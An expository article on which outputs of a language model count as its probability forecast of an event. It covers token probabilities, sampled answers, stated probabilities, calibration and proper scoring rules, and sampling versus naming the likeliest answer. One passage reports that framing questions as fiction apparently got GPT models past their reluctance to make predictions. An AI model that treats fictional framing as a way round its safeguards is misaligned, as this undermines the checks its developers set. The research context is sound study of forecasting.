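# Which of a language model's outputs should count as its forecast of an event

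## What can be read as a forecast from a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and picking one. People increasingly ask such models about future events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models and model variants on 1,367 events from a prediction market, most of them sports events. A forecast here is a probability for an event, and a language model produces more than one number that could be read as that probability.

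Suppose a language model's internal estimate of the chance that the central bank will cut its rate in March is 70%. We could try to recover that estimate in several ways. We could ask "Will the central bank cut its rate in March?" and look up the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the start of its reply, which might be 0.55. We could have the model answer 20 separate times and count the answers that amount to "Yes", perhaps 19 of them, or 95%. Or we could ask for a probability, and the model might write "65%". These figures are illustrative, but the same model could easily produce all three. If "Yes" gets 0.55 and "No" gets 0.05, the remaining 0.40 is spread over words such as "It", "The" or "Probably" that open longer replies, and most of those replies may also predict a cut.

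The literature has no settled vocabulary for these numbers, so some definitions are useful. A *token probability*, such as the 0.55, is the probability a model assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. A *completion probability* is the probability it assigns to a whole continuation of several tokens. A *sampled frequency*, such as the 95%, is the share of independently generated answers that name a given outcome. A *stated probability*, such as the "65%", is one the model writes in its answer, and many papers call it "verbalized". The *event probability* is how likely a cut is, given the information available, and a model can be wrong about it. A *readout* is any procedure that turns a model's outputs into one probability for an event.

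### How a model assigns a probability to a sentence

For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentials are positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A gap of 2.4 makes one token about 11 times as probable as another, which is the ratio between the 0.55 for "Yes" and the 0.05 for "No". Software that exposes these probabilities usually returns their logarithms, commonly called "logprobs". Much commercial software does not expose them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's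 Bedrock as examples of interfaces that return none. Users of such interfaces have only sampled answers and stated probabilities.

The probability of a longer continuation comes from multiplying. For a continuation of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, after a text x, the formula is

p(w₁ … wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose the text is "At its March meeting the central bank decided to" and the continuation is "cut its rate". If the model gives "cut" a probability of 0.4, then "its" 0.5, then "rate" 0.9, the completion probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. This is the probability of that wording rather than of a rate cut, because "lower borrowing costs" would describe the same event and has its own probability.

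The product also tends to shrink as a sentence gets longer, because each additional token multiplies it by a probability of at most one. Kim and Kang (2026) correct for this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for the three tokens above is the cube root of 0.18, or about 0.56. This removes the effect of length, but the result is no longer the probability of the sentence. "Token confidence" in a paper may therefore refer to either the product or the geometric mean.

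### What training does to the probabilities

Developers usually train a model in stages, and what the token probabilities approximate changes along the way.

A base model is pretrained on a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On average, this penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, class this as *distribution estimation*, which means learning to match how often outputs occur in the data. A perfect base model would continue "the central bank decided to" with "cut" as often as texts of that kind do. Whether the frequency of that wording matches how often central banks cut rates depends on who wrote the texts and which meetings they wrote about.

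Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same penalty and changes the data. The model now trains on instructions paired with responses, which developers have chosen to include only helpful ones, so its probabilities move toward the distribution of good responses. If the sample responses to questions like the one about the central bank name whichever outcome is more likely, a model that imitates them perfectly will give "Yes" a probability close to 1, although its estimate of what the bank will do has not changed. Wagner and Abend call the task of returning the single output that scores best *response prediction*.

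In reward training, the model generates responses, a reward function grades each one, and the training procedure makes highly graded responses more probable. The grades often come from a second model trained on human judgements. More recently, developers have also used this kind of reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning chain, the text a model generates before its final answer. As Wagner and Abend point out, each reward is given to a single output and never to a distribution, so the total reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-graded response. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained probabilities, which stops the model from reaching that extreme. How close it gets varies between models and has to be measured. A model that has gone through instruction tuning or reward training is called a *post-trained* model, and nearly all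 the models that the public uses are post-trained.

### Asking for the probability, and readouts in between

When a model states a probability, the forecast can be read from the answer itself instead of inferred from word frequencies. Wagner and Abend call this *second-order prediction*, in which the model returns a distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome. Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) call it a "direct forecast" in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, where they had models forecast how negotiations and online arguments would end. A small program called a parser then finds the number in the reply. The reply is still generated text, though, so a model that wrote "65%" also gave some probability to "70%" and "60%" and might have written one of those on another run.

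Models can also state a probability in words, but without a defined scale, a reader can only guess what number a word like "likely" stands for. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines a scale in the prompt, with ten phrases from "No chance" for 0.0–0.1 to "Almost certain" for 0.9–1.0. "Likely" covers 0.6–0.7 and "Very good chance" covers 0.7–0.8, so a written 65% would be "Likely" and a belief of exactly 70% falls on the border between the two phrases.

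Several hybrid readouts ask the model about the event but take the number from token probabilities, as with the 0.55 in the example. Sicilia and colleagues call this an "implicit forecast": they ask whether the outcome will occur and read the softmax probability of an affirmative token such as "yes". Because some probability falls on neither "Yes" nor "No", one can either keep the raw 0.55 or divide it by the total for the two answers, which gives 0.55 / 0.60, or about 0.92. In their corpora the choice changed the forecast by less than 1% on average, so they kept the raw probability, computed over the whole vocabulary. The difference is presumably this small only when a model puts nearly all its probability on the two expected answers, as a model tuned on yes-or-no questions would.

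*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the other well-known hybrid, P(True). The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt then shows the model the question and that answer and has it judge whether the answer is true or false. The readout is the probability of "True". For the central bank, the proposal might be "The bank will cut its rate in March". Because the wording of the proposal is fixed beforehand, the probability is no longer split among different phrasings. Performance improved when the researchers showed the model several of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. However, nothing in the procedure forces the values for "will cut" and "will not cut" to add up to one.

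P(True) is a probability that an answer is correct, and much of the research on model confidence deals with correctness, usually on trivia or exam questions. For a yes-or-no event, confidence of 0.8 in the answer "No" is a forecast of 0.2 for the event. Kadavath and colleagues also trained an output called P(IK), for "I know", which estimates whether the model will answer a given question correctly. It doesn't give the probability of an event such as a rate cut.

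One can also combine the written number with the probabilities behind it. The method in *ConfTuner* (2025) has the model write its answer followed by a confidence, and takes the logits of the tokens 0 to 100 at the point where the number will appear. A softmax over those tokens alone gives a full distribution over the percentages the model could have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues work digit by digit and compute an expected value:

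10 × Σ d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

If the model gives the tens digit "6" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4, the tens digit contributes 64 to the forecast. If the units digit is "5" with probability 0.7 and "0" with probability 0.3, it contributes 3.5, so the readout is 67.5%, whereas the written text had 65%. The formula treats the two digits as independent, although the researchers concede that they are not. An exact calculation would need the probabilities of the units digits that follow each possible tens digit, but standard interfaces return these only for the tens digit that the model wrote.

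### How to tell a good probability from a bad one

We can check a 70% forecast only as part of a collection of forecasts, because a single March meeting ends with a cut or without one, and either result is consistent with 70%. A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability it uses. In symbols, with o = 1 for an event that happens and o = 0 for one that does not, the average of o over all cases with forecast p equals p.

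*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a set of forecasts departs from perfect calibration. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and finds the absolute difference in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasts average 0.90 and 48 of those events happen (80%), while the other 40 forecasts average 0.30 and 12 of those events happen (30%). With these two bins, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin, whereas Kim and Kang by default divide the scale into ten equal widths, so the ECE can differ somewhat between papers even for identical forecasts.

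Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If a bank cuts its rate at 30% of its meetings, a forecaster who says 30% before every meeting is perfectly calibrated but gives no information specific to the March meeting. Yang and colleagues give a sharper example, in which two events have true chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Alice forecasts 1 and 0, and Bob forecasts 0.5 for both. Bob's calibration error is zero, since half of his events happen on average, and Alice's is 0.1, but most people would prefer Alice's forecasts.

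AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic) measures whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so halving every forecast would make well-calibrated forecasts poorly calibrated without changing their AUROC.

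Evaluators judge both qualities at once by scoring each forecast against the outcome. The *Brier score* is the squared difference (p − o)² between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over events. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens has an infinite average score, however good the other forecasts are. Base training minimises the same score on tokens.

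Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the one it reports. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

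The last term does not contain p, so the report cannot affect it. The term before it is a square, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. So p = q is the only best report, and the score is *strictly* proper. The log score is also strictly proper, because the derivative of −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) with respect to p is zero only at p = q, where the expression has its minimum. ECE lacks this property. Bob got his perfect result by forecasting 0.5 for events that he may well have known were nearly certain or nearly impossible.

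Brier scores tend to be close together, so Sicilia and colleagues also report a *Brier skill score*, 1 − BS / BS_ref. BS is the forecaster's Brier score, and BS_ref is the Brier score of a reference forecaster, such as one who always predicts the average outcome. A skill score of 0.09 means the forecaster's Brier score is 9% lower, and so better, than the reference's.

### The same model under different readouts

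Suppose the true chance q of a March cut is 0.7, which is also the model's own estimate. A reported probability p then has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the expected log score can be calculated in the same way.

| Reported probability of a cut | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, the belief itself | 0.2100 | 0.611 |
| 0.65, the written number | 0.2125 | 0.616 |
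| 0.55, the token probability of "Yes" | 0.2325 | 0.658 |
| 0.95, the share of 20 answers | 0.2725 | 0.935 |
| 1, certainty in the likeliest outcome | 0.3000 | infinite |
| 1 or 0, one sampled outcome taken as certain | 0.4200 | infinite |

Even the honest 0.70 costs 0.21, because the event is uncertain and no report can remove that. A report of certainty in the likeliest outcome, the *mode* of the distribution, adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The last row describes someone who lets a model with a 70% belief draw a single answer in proportion to that belief and then treats the answer as settled. Seven times in ten the draw is "Yes" and the expected score is 0.30; three times in ten it is "No", and then the score is (0 − 0.7)² + 0.21 = 0.70. The average is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.42, far worse than the 0.25 of a person who always answers "fifty-fifty". (A grader who counts only right and wrong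 answers would still reward naming the mode, which is a different game with a different best move.)

The rows for 0.65, 0.55 and 0.95 all describe one model with one belief. An evaluator who used only the token probability of "Yes" would call the model hesitant, one who counted sampled answers would call it almost certain, and one who read the written number would call it nearly right.

The measured differences can also be large. Merdjanovska and colleagues applied several readouts to the open model Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, including judging whether a film review is favourable. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.235 and an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.283 and 0.623 for the token probability of the chosen label, and 0.296 and 0.573 for the frequency over four samples. These tasks involve labelling existing texts with known answers, so the ranking may not carry over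 to future events. Yang and colleagues did find a gap for future events as well, where GPT-5's Brier score was 0.165 using stated probabilities and 0.239 using the share of "Yes" answers in ten queries.

A single kind of readout can vary just as widely with the prompt. Kim and Kang tested five open post-trained models on four sets of factual questions, giving 20 combinations. They held each model's answers fixed and read the token probabilities of those answers after different prompts, using the geometric mean described above. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Compared with the share of answers that were right, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the longer prompt.

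## When does the probability of a completion match the probability of the event?

A base model's completion probabilities estimate how often texts continue in a given way. To infer the chance of a rate cut from them, we need to know something about the people who write such texts, such as what they had seen and what they thought worth mentioning. Wagner and Abend formalize the problem by imagining a writer who has beliefs about an event and a purpose in writing, then working out what a model would output if it matched such writers perfectly.

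### Several wordings for one outcome

The simplest complication is phrasing. Suppose the model divides its probability among the continuations of "At its March meeting the central bank decided to" like this:

| Continuation | Completion probability |
|---|---|
| "cut its rate" | 0.18 |
| "lower borrowing costs" | 0.14 |
| "reduce its rate by a quarter point" | 0.10 |
| "leave its rate unchanged" | 0.18 |
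| anything that reports neither outcome, such as "publish new forecasts" | 0.40 |

Comparing only "cut its rate" with "leave its rate unchanged" gives a cut a probability of 0.18 / 0.36, or 50%. But the three wordings of a cut add up to 0.42, and counting them all gives 0.42 / 0.60, or 70%. An outcome that people can describe in many ways looks less likely than it should when we count each wording separately. Wagner and Abend call this surface-form competition, after a 2021 paper by Holtzman and colleagues.

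The usual remedy is the sum that we have just done by hand:

P(y | x) = Σ p(w | x), over all continuations w that mean y

Someone has to decide which outcome each continuation counts toward. If the question is about a coin toss and a possible answer is "Probably heads", it is unclear how much of that answer's probability should go to heads. A longer text may mention several events. Dividing by 0.60 also assumes that writers are as likely to leave out the decision after a cut as after no change.

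Comparing the probabilities of a sentence and its negation does not give a reliable forecast either, because the negated sentence has an extra word and therefore an extra factor in its product. Suppose the two sentences are "The central bank will cut its rate in March" and "The central bank will not cut its rate in March". After "The central bank will", a model gives "cut" a probability of 0.30 and "not" 0.10. After "will not", it gives "cut" 0.20, and the rest of the sentence is equally probable in both cases. The comparison is then between 0.30 and 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, which gives a cut a probability of 0.30 / 0.32, or 94%. The factor of 0.20 is low because "will not" can also lead to "raise", "change" or "comment", which has little to do with the chance of a cut. People also tend to write that something will not happen when somebody had expected it to, so the frequency of negated sentences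 depends on what was in the news.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) also argues that raw token probabilities need converting before they can be read as probabilities of events. But the events in that paper are of a different kind, because the converted number estimates whether a continuation belongs to the set that the model treats as valid at that point in the text. A continuation can easily be valid in this sense and still make a false claim about the central bank.

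### A writer who saw the outcome

Suppose each outcome has only one wording and the writer knows what happened. Wagner and Abend show that if such writers always report the outcome truthfully, the completion probability equals the event probability. Truthful reports of one particular March meeting would all agree, so the 70% has to come from many meetings that the prompt doesn't distinguish. If 70% of those meetings ended in a cut and each produced one report, "cut" follows the prompt 70% of the time, and a perfect base model gives it a probability of 0.7. If the prompt contains nothing about inflation or the bank's recent statements, the model would only give the average over all meetings, which may be far from the chance of a cut at this one.

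Real writers don't report everything they see. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, a result of Paik and colleagues (2021) that Wagner and Abend cite, presumably because people who write about a yellow banana rarely mention its colour. The general name for this is *reporting bias*. For the central bank, suppose that each cut leads to ten articles that state the decision, and each meeting without a cut leads to four. The share of those articles that report a cut is

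(0.7 × 10) / (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) = 7 / 8.2 ≈ 0.85

A model could match these texts perfectly and still give a probability 15 percentage points too high. Weighting the two kinds of article could correct this, but only with good estimates of the ten and the four. Writers may also lie or misunderstand what they saw, and weighting would not correct for either.

### A writer who has to guess

Most text about a future event comes from people who do not know how it will turn out. For them Wagner and Abend give this formula:

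p(w_y | w_x) = Σ_f p(f | w_x) · p(f(b) = y)

Here w_x is the prompt, w_y is the text that names outcome y, and b stands for the writer's beliefs. Each f is a rule for turning beliefs into a written answer, such as "name the most likely outcome" or "pick an outcome at random, in proportion to how likely it seems". The factor p(f | w_x) is the probability that a writer in the situation described by the prompt follows rule f, and p(f(b) = y) is the probability that this rule produces y. The completion probability therefore depends on both writers' beliefs and the rules they use to turn those beliefs into answers.

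The probability of a completion equals the probability of the event if two conditions hold. The first is *correct belief*, which means that the writers' estimates match the actual chance. The second is *faithful reporting*, which means that writers name each outcome as often as they believe it will happen. (The term is a little misleading, because a faithful reporter will sometimes predict the outcome they consider less likely.) Errors in belief and reporting could also cancel out, but there is no reason to expect that in general.

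Suppose every writer correctly believes that a cut has a 70% chance. If they all pick an outcome at random in proportion to their belief, the completion "cut" gets a probability of 0.7. If they all name their best guess, it gets 1, or slightly less if a few are careless. If a fifth pick in proportion and the rest name their best guess, it gets 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94. People asked for a prediction normally name their best guess, since it is right more often. Someone who sees only the 0.94 cannot tell whether the writers were 94% or 70% sure.

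Writers also disagree with each other. Suppose that 80% of them put the chance of a cut at 0.8 and the other 20% put it at 0.3. The average belief is again 0.7, but if they all name their best guess, 80% of them write "cut". The completion probability is now the share of writers who think a cut is more likely than not, which can be too high or too low as a forecast. In an example that Wagner and Abend base on a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10% of answers say that the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced these answers would give a flat Earth a 10% probability, which is too high given the evidence. The share can be too low when many people judge independently. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, so a 70% share is too low a probability for the majority's answer. People who predict rate decisions mostly read the same news,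 so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and the majority's advantage over a single person would be smaller.

A user can influence the factor p(f | w_x) through the prompt. A few example answers before the question make the rules that would have produced those answers more probable. Post-training changes the same factor more permanently. Either the prompt or post-training can change the completion probability without changing the beliefs behind it.

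### Base models on factual questions

Although the match depends on many conditions, researchers have found that base models' probabilities are well calibrated when checked against facts. Multiple-choice questions suited early tests because the letter of the answer is a single token, so different wordings do not compete for probability. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on such questions in 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found good calibration in the base version of GPT-4 and worse calibration after post-training, and it became a standard reference for both results. These models are several generations old.

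Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether this also holds for free-text answers, where wordings do compete. They put five worked examples in the prompt, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped the answers by meaning, using text matching or a second model. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was correct. They ran more than 650 evaluations on four sets of trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, so a model can answer far fewer questions correctly than another and still be equally well calibrated.

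Many post-trained models in the same tests were badly calibrated, and usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the base version of Mistral-7B with an instruction-tuned version and a version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also shows marked overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 after DPO. Instruction tuning uses the same penalty as base training, so it makes sense that it harms calibration less, although its effect must depend a lot on the answers it trains the model to imitate.

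### Why calibrated models can come from uncalibrated writers

The training penalty for a base model depends on the words that come next in a text, not on how confident the writer was in them, so the model need not inherit people's frequent overconfidence. Someone who compiles a quiz may feel certain of every answer, including the wrong ones, but most of the answers will still be correct. The model has to predict which answer the text will give, and it is uncertain mainly because it has not learned every fact. If it is calibrated about the text and the text is mostly right, it will be approximately calibrated about the facts. But if 30% of texts named the same wrong city as a country's capital, a perfect base model would give that city a probability of 30%.

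Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this should work for meanings and not only for single tokens. Take all the questions on which a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting every wording, and suppose this answer is right only 60% of the time. We could lower the total for that answer from 0.7 to 0.6 and raise everything else in proportion, leaving the relative probabilities of the different wordings alone. The part of the average penalty that depends on the choice of answer then falls from

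−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

An easy adjustment would have lowered the miscalibrated model's penalty. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its penalty. They then assume that base training makes the improvements that are easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they have only partly proved it.

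An improvement is easy only if the model can predict roughly what its answer will be before it writes anything, because shifting probability from one answer to another requires adjusting the first token. That is simple for "What is the capital of France?" When a model works out a mathematics problem in a reasoning chain, the final answer may be unknown until the end, and the base models did lose their calibration when they reasoned before answering such problems. They were underconfident. On one set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always correct but made up well under 100% of the samples. The researchers tested the explanation more directly by training a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. The easier this prediction was for a model, the better calibrated it was.

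The argument applies to words that name an answer. A base model that completes "Probability in %:" is predicting which number a person would have written there. If people exaggerate or round to the nearest ten, a perfect base model will do the same.

### From known facts to future events

Calibration on trivia questions may not carry over to forecasts of an interest-rate decision, because Nakkiran and colleagues predict calibration only for questions that resemble the training data. They must also assume that the model can't easily be improved on any individual test set, which is reasonable if such questions make up a fair part of the training text.

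A model can be well calibrated on a set of questions overall but badly calibrated on some of them. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of its answers to 700 questions. Of these, 600 concern settled facts, and it gets 570 right. The other 100 concern events whose outcomes are unavailable to it, and it gets 60 right. It is right on 630 of the 700, or 90%, yet it is 30 points overconfident on the questions that call for a forecast. Training does push the model to treat the two groups differently, because doing so would lower the training loss. But most events in the training text are over, and other documents there often give the result, so the model may have had little practice at being uncertain about them.

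Also, people writing about a past rate decision can look it up, while people writing about the next one have to guess, and most of them will name the outcome they think most likely. A base model could therefore be calibrated on questions about capital cities and still give "cut" a probability of 0.94 when the commentators it imitates put the chance of a cut at 0.7. The tests by Nakkiran and colleagues include no future events, so we can't tell from them how far the good results extend to forecasting.

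### Stories set after the event

One possible solution is to write the prompt as though the event had already happened, so that the text seems to come from someone who saw the outcome. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April and June 2023. Both models' training data officially ended in September 2021. The direct prompt listed the nominees for a 2022 Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants with separate accounts each ran every prompt 50 times, for a total of 100 answers per prompt. The table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that named the actual winner.

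| Award | Winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

GPT-3.5's stories were less accurate. They named Smith 80% of the time and DeBose 73%, but they named J. K. Simmons instead of Kotsur in 83 of 100 trials and never named *CODA* as Best Picture.

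Refusals explain part of the difference between the prompts. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 made no prediction in almost half of the trials and named several people in another 26%. Only 26 answers named one actor, and 19 of those (73%) named Smith. For Best Actress, the stories seem to have done more than avoid refusals. Of the 59 direct answers that named one of the three main candidates, 13 (22%) named Chastain, compared with 42% of all the stories. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had made the models reluctant to predict and that asking for fiction got around this.

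Even the best results are hard to accept as probabilities. The training data ended six months before the ceremony and before any of the season's earlier awards, so a 100% chance for Kotsur would have been unreasonable even though he won. Five awards from a single evening are also far too few to test calibration. A story has its own demands, too: its writer may choose a winner who suits the scene. Both models were post-trained, so their outputs need not follow the frequencies of any body of text. (The revised version of the paper has the title *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024), where "base" presumably means ChatGPT as it came, without further tuning.)

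The same researchers tried economic data, which the models refused to predict when asked directly. They prompted the models with a story in which Jerome Powell, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and recites the past year's inflation and unemployment rates month by month. The range of GPT-4's answers included the true unemployment rate in every month. The true inflation rate was an outlier among the answers in eight of the months, and the answers were closer to what consumers had expected in surveys than to what happened. This would fit a model that had learned people's expectations from its training texts and repeated them even when the story called for actual figures. When the prompt added that Russia had invaded Ukraine, which should have helped, the inflation figures were lower and less accurate.

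The models may also have been recalling outcomes rather than forecasting them. To check for leaked knowledge, Pham and Cunningham asked the models about lottery numbers, basketball results and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. The models failed to answer correctly, but widely reported news could still have leaked into their training. A commenter on the blog post *are language models good at making predictions* mentioned anecdotal evidence that an early version of GPT-4 occasionally had information about major world events after its training cutoff, presumably from post-training. The winners of the main Academy Awards would be more likely to leak this way than lottery numbers.

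A larger test did not reproduce the advantage. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) used 464 Metaculus forecasting questions and gave the models the same news summaries with a direct prompt and with a story prompt. Most models did worse with the story. OpenAI's o3, scored on the median of five predictions, went from a Brier score of 0.135 to 0.199, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.195 to 0.242. Qwen3-235B improved slightly, from 0.192 to 0.187. These models seldom refused a direct question, so there were few refusals for a story prompt to prevent.

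Lu's scene also differed from an awards ceremony. It took place on the day the question was due to be settled and showed two well-known forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, in conversation. Lu had to stress in the prompt that the two are never wrong, because otherwise the model sometimes wrote a scene in which they discussed a failed prediction.

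## Should a rational predictor give the most likely answer or sample one?

Suppose a predictor thinks a March rate cut has a 70% chance and has to write either "cut" or "no cut". It can write "cut" every time, or it can sample its answer and write "cut" 70% of the time. A language model's output probability for "cut" would be 1 under the first policy and 0.7 under the second, although the belief is the same. The rational policy depends on how the answer will be scored.

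### One answer, marked right or wrong

Say the predictor gets one point for naming what happens and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability it assigns to a cut and r the probability with which it says "cut". It gets the point if it says "cut" and the bank cuts, or if it says "no cut" and the bank doesn't, so its expected score is

rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

For q = 0.7 this comes to 0.3 + 0.4r. The score rises with r, so it is highest at r = 1, where the predictor is right 70% of the time. If it samples in proportion to its belief, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. It loses the other 12 points by sometimes answering "no cut", which is right only 30% of the time.

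The same holds for any number of outcomes. The expected score is an average of the outcomes' probabilities, weighted by how often the predictor names each one, and an average can't be higher than its largest member. (If two outcomes tie for most likely, any mixture of the two does equally well.)

Under other marking schemes, the best answer may not be the mode. Suppose a predictor of how far the bank will cut gives no change a probability of 0.3, a quarter point 0.25 and half a point 0.45. If the grader deducts the size of the error, the mode, "half a point", loses 0.2125 points on average and "a quarter point" loses only 0.1875, so the least likely answer is the best one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, makes a similar point about whole texts, for which all-or-nothing marking gives a close paraphrase of the right text the same score as nonsense.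 One alternative is to draw many texts from the model and return the one with the highest average similarity to them.

Even then, the predictor gains nothing by choosing at random. Its expected score would be the average of the possible answers' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best of them.

### A whole distribution, scored by log loss

Scoring the output probabilities themselves changes the best strategy. Under log loss, the best output probability for a cut is the predictor's belief, 0.7, for the reason given earlier for reported probabilities. The table compares the two kinds of score for a predictor whose belief of 70% is correct.

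| Output probability of "cut" | Answers that are right, if sampled | Expected log loss of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 58% | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 66% | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 69.6% | 1.389 |
| 1 | 70% | infinite |

Above 0.7, every gain in accuracy makes the log loss worse. No output distribution can be best on both accuracy and log loss unless the predictor is certain or considers the outcomes equally likely.

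Base training uses log loss. Aboulalaâ explains that, apart from changes of scale, it is the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss for a text can therefore be a sum over its tokens. A model that minimises this loss and then samples from its probabilities will reproduce the frequencies in the data.

When outputs are long, the most likely one can be a poor description of what to expect. Suppose ten meetings each have an independent 70% chance of a cut. The most likely sequence is ten cuts in a row, but its probability is only 0.7¹⁰, or under 3%. The probability of exactly seven cuts, in any order, is about 27%. Someone who wants a realistic scenario for the next ten meetings should therefore sample one. Aboulalaâ gives a similar reason for sampling in chat systems, where the most probable long text tends to be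 flat and repetitive.

A small change in wording can turn a task that calls for sampling into one that calls for the most likely answer. After the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should assign "are" the probability that it comes next in real text. If the prompt instead quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to follow, the correct reply is always the most frequent next word. Wagner and Abend criticise a 2023 paper by Hu and Levy for expecting the same probabilities in both cases. By the same reasoning, completions of "the central bank decided to" and replies to "What will the central bank decide?" should have different distributions.

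### When sampling is the better policy

Randomising helps when an opponent can exploit a predictable answer. Suppose a central bank wanted to prove a forecaster wrong and knew the forecaster's rule. A forecaster who always said "cut" would never be right. One who said "cut" 70% of the time would be right 30% of the time, because the bank would leave its rate alone. One who tossed a fair coin would be right half the time whatever the bank did. The best mixture here is 50/50, regardless of the forecaster's original 70% belief. Adversarial games are therefore a reason to randomise, but not to sample from one's beliefs.

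The case for sampling is stronger when the model is meant to imitate people. A researcher who uses a model to simulate 1,000 survey respondents needs the answers to vary as people's answers do. Wagner and Abend object that sampling hides this variety from anyone who sees only one answer. In their flat-Earth example, about one user in ten would get a confident assertion that the Earth is flat, and no user would learn how opinion is divided. A single reply that reports the share of people holding each view avoids this problem. Their objection is a good argument about ordinary users, but a simulation may still need individual respondents. In both cases, the frequencies describe opinion and are not a forecast.

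There is also a case in which sampling in exact proportion to belief is optimal. Suppose a company runs two copies of a model that cannot communicate, and it prepares a plan for each outcome that at least one copy names. It wants to have a plan for whatever happens. If both copies always say "cut", it is prepared 70% of the time. If each says "cut" with probability r, the company is unprepared with probability

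q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

The derivative with respect to r is zero at r = q. With r = q = 0.7, the company is unprepared 21% of the time, which is the lowest rate that two copies following the same rule can achieve. The best r equals q only when there are two copies. With three, each should answer "cut" about 60% of the time, and with ten, about 52%. If someone could coordinate the copies, they would assign one to each outcome, and the company would always be prepared. If the company scored each copy's answer separately, both copies should name the most likely outcome.

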